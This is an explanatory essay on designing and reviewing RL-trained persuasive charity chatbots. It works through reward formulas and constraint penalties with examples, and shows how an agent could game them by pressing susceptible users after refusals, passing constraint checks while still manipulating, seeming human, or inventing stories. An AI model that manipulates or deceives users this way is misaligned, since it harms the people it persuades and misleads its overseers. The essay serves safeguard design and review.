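*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* includes a reward term that appears to protect users. It subtracts 0.2 when a user changes their mind, to discourage "fickle commitments or retractions". The term works as intended if the agent responds by seeking only promises that people mean, but it can also reward worse behavior.

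If a user who has agreed to give $1 starts to have doubts, the agent earns 0.8 if the user gives and 0.2 if the user withdraws, using the earlier values for this formula. The difference is 0.6, but it would be 0.4 without the penalty, so the penalty raises the agent's gain from preventing a withdrawal by half. The agent could earn that gain by answering the doubt honestly, by changing the subject, or by ending the conversation before the user has time to think. This is an inference from the formula. The simulations showed fewer and smaller changes of mind, which fits any of these explanations.

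The penalty also applies when a user refuses in the conversation and then privately gives $1, which earns the agent 0.2 instead of 0.4. The term compares what the user agreed to with what the user gave. If agreement at any point counts, an agent that keeps pressing until the user says yes earns the full 0.8 when the donation matches the promise. So although the penalty seems to discourage the agent from working on people who have refused, wearing them down until they agree earns four times as much as leaving them to reconsider alone.

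(In practice the agent receives a prediction of this term, and a poor one, so its actual incentives follow the formula only loosely.)

Removing the penalty would increase the reward for a broken promise unless the designer also stops rewarding agreement. A cleaner fix is to reward only donations that the user still stands by after a cooling-off period. The agent would still gain by talking hesitant users out of withdrawing, so the designer could also stop it from persuading once the user first agrees. After that, the agent could only answer questions and explain how to cancel.

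### Penalties and prohibitions

Suppose the designer wants to limit how often the agent appeals to someone who has already refused. One method is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the decision process from the first section. Here the cost C is the number of appeals after a refusal in one conversation, and d is the most that the designer will accept on average:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

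E stands for the average over conversations and G for the return. Training usually handles the limit by turning it into a price, the multiplier λ, and maximising

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

After each round of training, λ rises if the average cost was above the limit and falls, though never below zero, if it was under:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

The step size η controls how quickly the price moves.

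The reward can include a fixed penalty, λ, for each appeal. If pressing everyone who refuses brings in an extra $0.05 per conversation on average and takes 0.3 extra appeals, each extra appeal brings in about $0.167. A λ of $0.17 would then make pressing everyone unprofitable.

Users differ widely around this average, though. Suppose 2% of users each give $1.80 more after three more appeals. They account for 3.6 of the 5 cents gained per user on average, but only 0.06 of the 0.3 appeals. Each appeal to one of them gains $0.60, so after the penalty the agent still nets $1.80 − 3 × $0.17 = $1.29 per user in this group. An agent that can recognise these users will keep pressing them and leave everyone else alone.

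An adjustable price has the same weakness. Suppose the limit is 0.06 appeals per conversation and η = 0.5. In the first round the agent presses everyone, and λ rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.06) = $0.12. The agent then presses only the most susceptible 2% of users, because an appeal to anyone else gains only about 6 cents. This averages 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 appeals per conversation, which meets the limit exactly, so λ stops rising. The training log shows that the constraint is satisfied, although the most susceptible users each still get three appeals after saying no.

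Setting the limit at zero closes this gap, because a cost that can't be negative averages zero only if it is zero in every conversation. A penalty above $2 per appeal would also work here, since no user can give more than $2. Both prohibit the act in practice, and removing it from the action set is simpler. In a sales task with no ceiling on what a customer can spend, no fixed penalty is certain to deter the agent.

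To enforce a prohibition, the agent chooses the act with the highest Q-value among those permitted in the current state. The designer must apply the same restriction during training. Suppose that after a refusal the only permitted act is closing the conversation, which is worth 0, while the forbidden appeal has an estimated value of 0.30. If the training target takes the maximum over all acts, a blunt early request that provokes a refusal is credited with 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, which the finished agent can never obtain. If the target includes only permitted acts, the credit is zero, and the agent can learn to avoid provoking refusals.

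Penalties suit faults that do little harm each time, such as an overlong message. They are a poor safeguard against anything that could seriously hurt a few people, because the agent can still learn to do it when the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

### What counts as a refusal

The charity chatbot that Shi and colleagues tested on 790 people keeps making appeals after a refusal. If the user never agrees, it closes the conversation only when it has run out of appeals. Users could leave earlier, but only after ten turns.

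A rule that ends the conversation at the first refusal works only as well as the classifier that detects refusals. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of refusals and its errors are independent. Of the users who refuse every request, 20% would hear a second request and 4% a third. If the classifier also mistook 5% of other replies for refusals, the agent would end the conversation with 34% of willing users within eight turns.

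A classifier's errors in detecting refusals are unlikely to be independent, because a person tends to refuse in the same way each time. A classifier that misses "maybe later" once will probably miss it again, and people who refuse this gently may also find it hardest to refuse firmly. Classifiers for these conversations are often right only about two times in three, so a "No, thank you" button that ends the conversation without a classifier is a better safeguard.

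The designer also has to distinguish a refusal from a doubt. In an example from *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, a user said that Save the Children "has not convinced me". The human persuader responded by suggesting a small gift, and the user gave $0.05. The paper's model predicts that the user would have given $1.00 if the persuader had made a logical argument instead. Whether or not that prediction is right, the user had raised a question of evidence and may have wanted an answer. A rule that treated every negative reaction as a refusal would prevent the agent from giving one. A more sensible rule would let the agent answer the doubt once and then ask whether the user wants to continue, without asking for money again.

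Even a clear refusal doesn't always mean the agent should stop. In the wildfire task Zhang and colleagues studied, some residents resist at first because earlier fires missed them, and they could die if the agent gives up. Persistence is easier to justify there because the resident benefits, but the agent still has to be truthful. The automated operators often made plausible offers of help without following through. A designer could therefore make the action "promise a vehicle" available only after the dispatch system has assigned one.

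### Limits on requests and invented stories

A cap on donation requests must count every dialogue act in which the agent asks for money. If it counted only acts labeled "proposition of donation", it could miss the request for a larger gift that Shi and colleagues' chatbot makes once a user has agreed to donate.

To stop the agent from inventing a life for itself, the designer can remove personal stories and self-modelling from the action set. The agent would lose little, since these make up only 241 of the 2,576 persuasive sentences that Wang and colleagues labelled (about 9%). Some false claims would remain, because Shi and colleagues define a personal story as one about someone's experience of donating, which leaves out the sentence about raising kids in Syria. Their chatbot also has a separate module for answering users who ask whether it will donate. That answer needs to be a fixed sentence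 saying that the chatbot is a program and can't donate.

If an agent retrieves its sentences from old conversations, someone can read them all. At ten seconds each, the 4,313 sentences in Wang and colleagues' labelled set would take 12 hours. But in the personality-aware system, a language model writes a reply whenever the best recorded sentence scores below 0.8 for similarity. The designer could replace these replies with a fixed "I don't know", or check each one against a list of approved facts about the charity and block any claim that isn't on it. The check would block a claim before the user sees it, whereas a penalty in the reward only makes similar messages less likely later. The check can still let through a misleading selection of true facts.

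### Saying that the agent is a machine

Shi and colleagues also tested disclosure by randomly naming their chatbot either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The name appeared beside every message, so users saw it at least ten times. The label had almost no effect on what users believed. Afterwards, 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie".

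Users' beliefs did matter. Among users whose belief matched the name on the screen, the bot label multiplied the odds of donating by about 0.59. If half would have donated to "Jessie", about 37% would have donated to "Jessie (bot)". This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because people who took the chatbot for a human may differ in other ways from people who accepted that it was a machine. It still suggests that an agent rewarded for donations can gain by seeming human. The policy should therefore have no control over disclosure, and the designer should ask users what they thought they were talking to instead of assuming that they noticed a label.

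In the same group of users, those who thought they were talking to a human had about twice the odds of giving a different amount from what they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that people promise more to a human in order to look generous. If so, effective disclosure might reduce broken promises by making it easier to say no at the start. That would achieve the stated aim of the change-of-mind penalty without rewarding the agent for holding on to users who have doubts.

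### Finding the users who fare worst

Average results don't show whether an agent targets particular groups, so a reviewer needs to break them down by user group, starting with age and income. Shi and colleagues found that men, people with medium incomes and people who scored high on caring were more likely to donate. They looked for such patterns partly to prepare for unethical persuasion. A higher donation rate doesn't show that the agent exploited a group, so the reviewer should compare the groups on regret, refunds and appeals made after a refusal.

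The susceptible users may share no trait that a survey measures, since an agent can identify them from their replies alone. The reviewer should therefore also group users by what happened in the conversation. If the agent presses 2% of users, that is about 20 conversations in every 1,000. A search for conversations in which the user refused and later gave $1 or more could find most of these, and return few enough to read in full.

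Tests for manipulation can help with this search. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write conversations in which a chatbot steers a person towards a choice, such as a premium subscription. They told the models either to use a particular manipulative tactic, to be persuasive, or just to be helpful. Seven paid annotators who had passed a screening test then judged the conversations.

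| Instruction | Conversations judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| Use a manipulative tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

The 75% is the most worrying figure, because a designer might well give the same instruction to the model that writes a charity agent's sentences. Even if the policy chose only harmless acts, that model could express them manipulatively. The annotators marked 56% of the "persuasive" conversations as gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment), about a quarter as guilt-tripping and about a quarter as stoking fear.

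These figures need some caution because they come from 2024 models, and each model wrote both sides of the conversation, so no real person was resisting or giving in. Annotators also agreed poorly on gaslighting (an alpha of 0.38) and guilt-tripping (0.23), though they agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative (0.61). The comparison with the helpful version is more useful than the exact percentages, and a designer can repeat it with a current agent.

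Contro and colleagues also tested programs that detect manipulation and concluded that even the best, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wasn't reliable enough for oversight. An unreliable detector can still save a reviewer time. For example, if 20 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 16 manipulative conversations and 98 others. Most flags would be wrong, but the reviewer would have 114 conversations to read instead of 1,000. The detector would also miss four manipulative conversations, so it isn't enough on its own.

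### Legal limits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans concern persuasion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the bans. Agence Europe reported their publication on 4 February 2025. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

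Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

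A system can become manipulative without anyone intending it. According to the European Commission, it may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them, or learn to deceive through reinforcement learning because deception improves its performance. A designer therefore can't defend an agent by saying that nobody programmed it to lie.

Most of what the charity agent could do falls outside Article 5's prohibition because it would not cause significant harm. The guidelines consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each individual must be significant. The agent could raise $36,000 by pressing 20,000 people to donate, and each would lose only $1.80. An agent can therefore exploit users, in the sense defined in the previous section, without breaking Article 5.

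For insurance, however, the guidelines give the example of a system that targets older people with unnecessary policies and costs them their savings. Consumer law can also apply to a sales agent that falls below the AI Act's threshold, because authorities need to show only that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities matters for agents that adapt to the user. The Commission says that temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't, although exploiting it could fall under the ban on manipulation. The guidelines treat accidental bias more leniently than deliberate targeting, unless the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in such an economic situation, knows that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it. A review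 broken down by user group can give the company this knowledge, so it needs to be ready to act on the results. Avoiding the review is no defence, since the guidelines also take into account what the company could reasonably have foreseen.

According to the guidelines, a visible notice that the user is talking to AI can reduce the risk, but deception may still work despite it. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but a designer who releases one to the public loses that exemption.

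The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which added two prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers. The regulation's reasoning appears in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new bans cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so neither is about persuasion. A California law in effect since July 2019 requires commercial chatbots to identify themselves, according to Shi and colleagues.

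### A review list

Someone who has to approve a persuasive agent could ask for the following before real users talk to it:

1. A hand calculation of the reward for a willing donor, a user who refuses, a user who gives in after refusing and a user who withdraws. If wearing down a refusal scores higher than accepting it, a rule outside the reward has to prevent it.
2. A button that ends the conversation, and a demonstration that the agent sends nothing afterwards.
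3. The share of real refusals that the classifier misses, with a separate figure for polite ones.
4. The name of the person who read every stored sentence, and the check that applies to sentences the agent writes itself.
5. Test users' answers when asked whether they were talking to a person or a program.
6. Every test conversation in which someone refused or mentioned money trouble and then gave.
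7. Refunds and regret after a week, by user group, compared with a group that received one plain request.
8. A result that would lead to switching the agent off, agreed in advance, and a person with the authority to do it.
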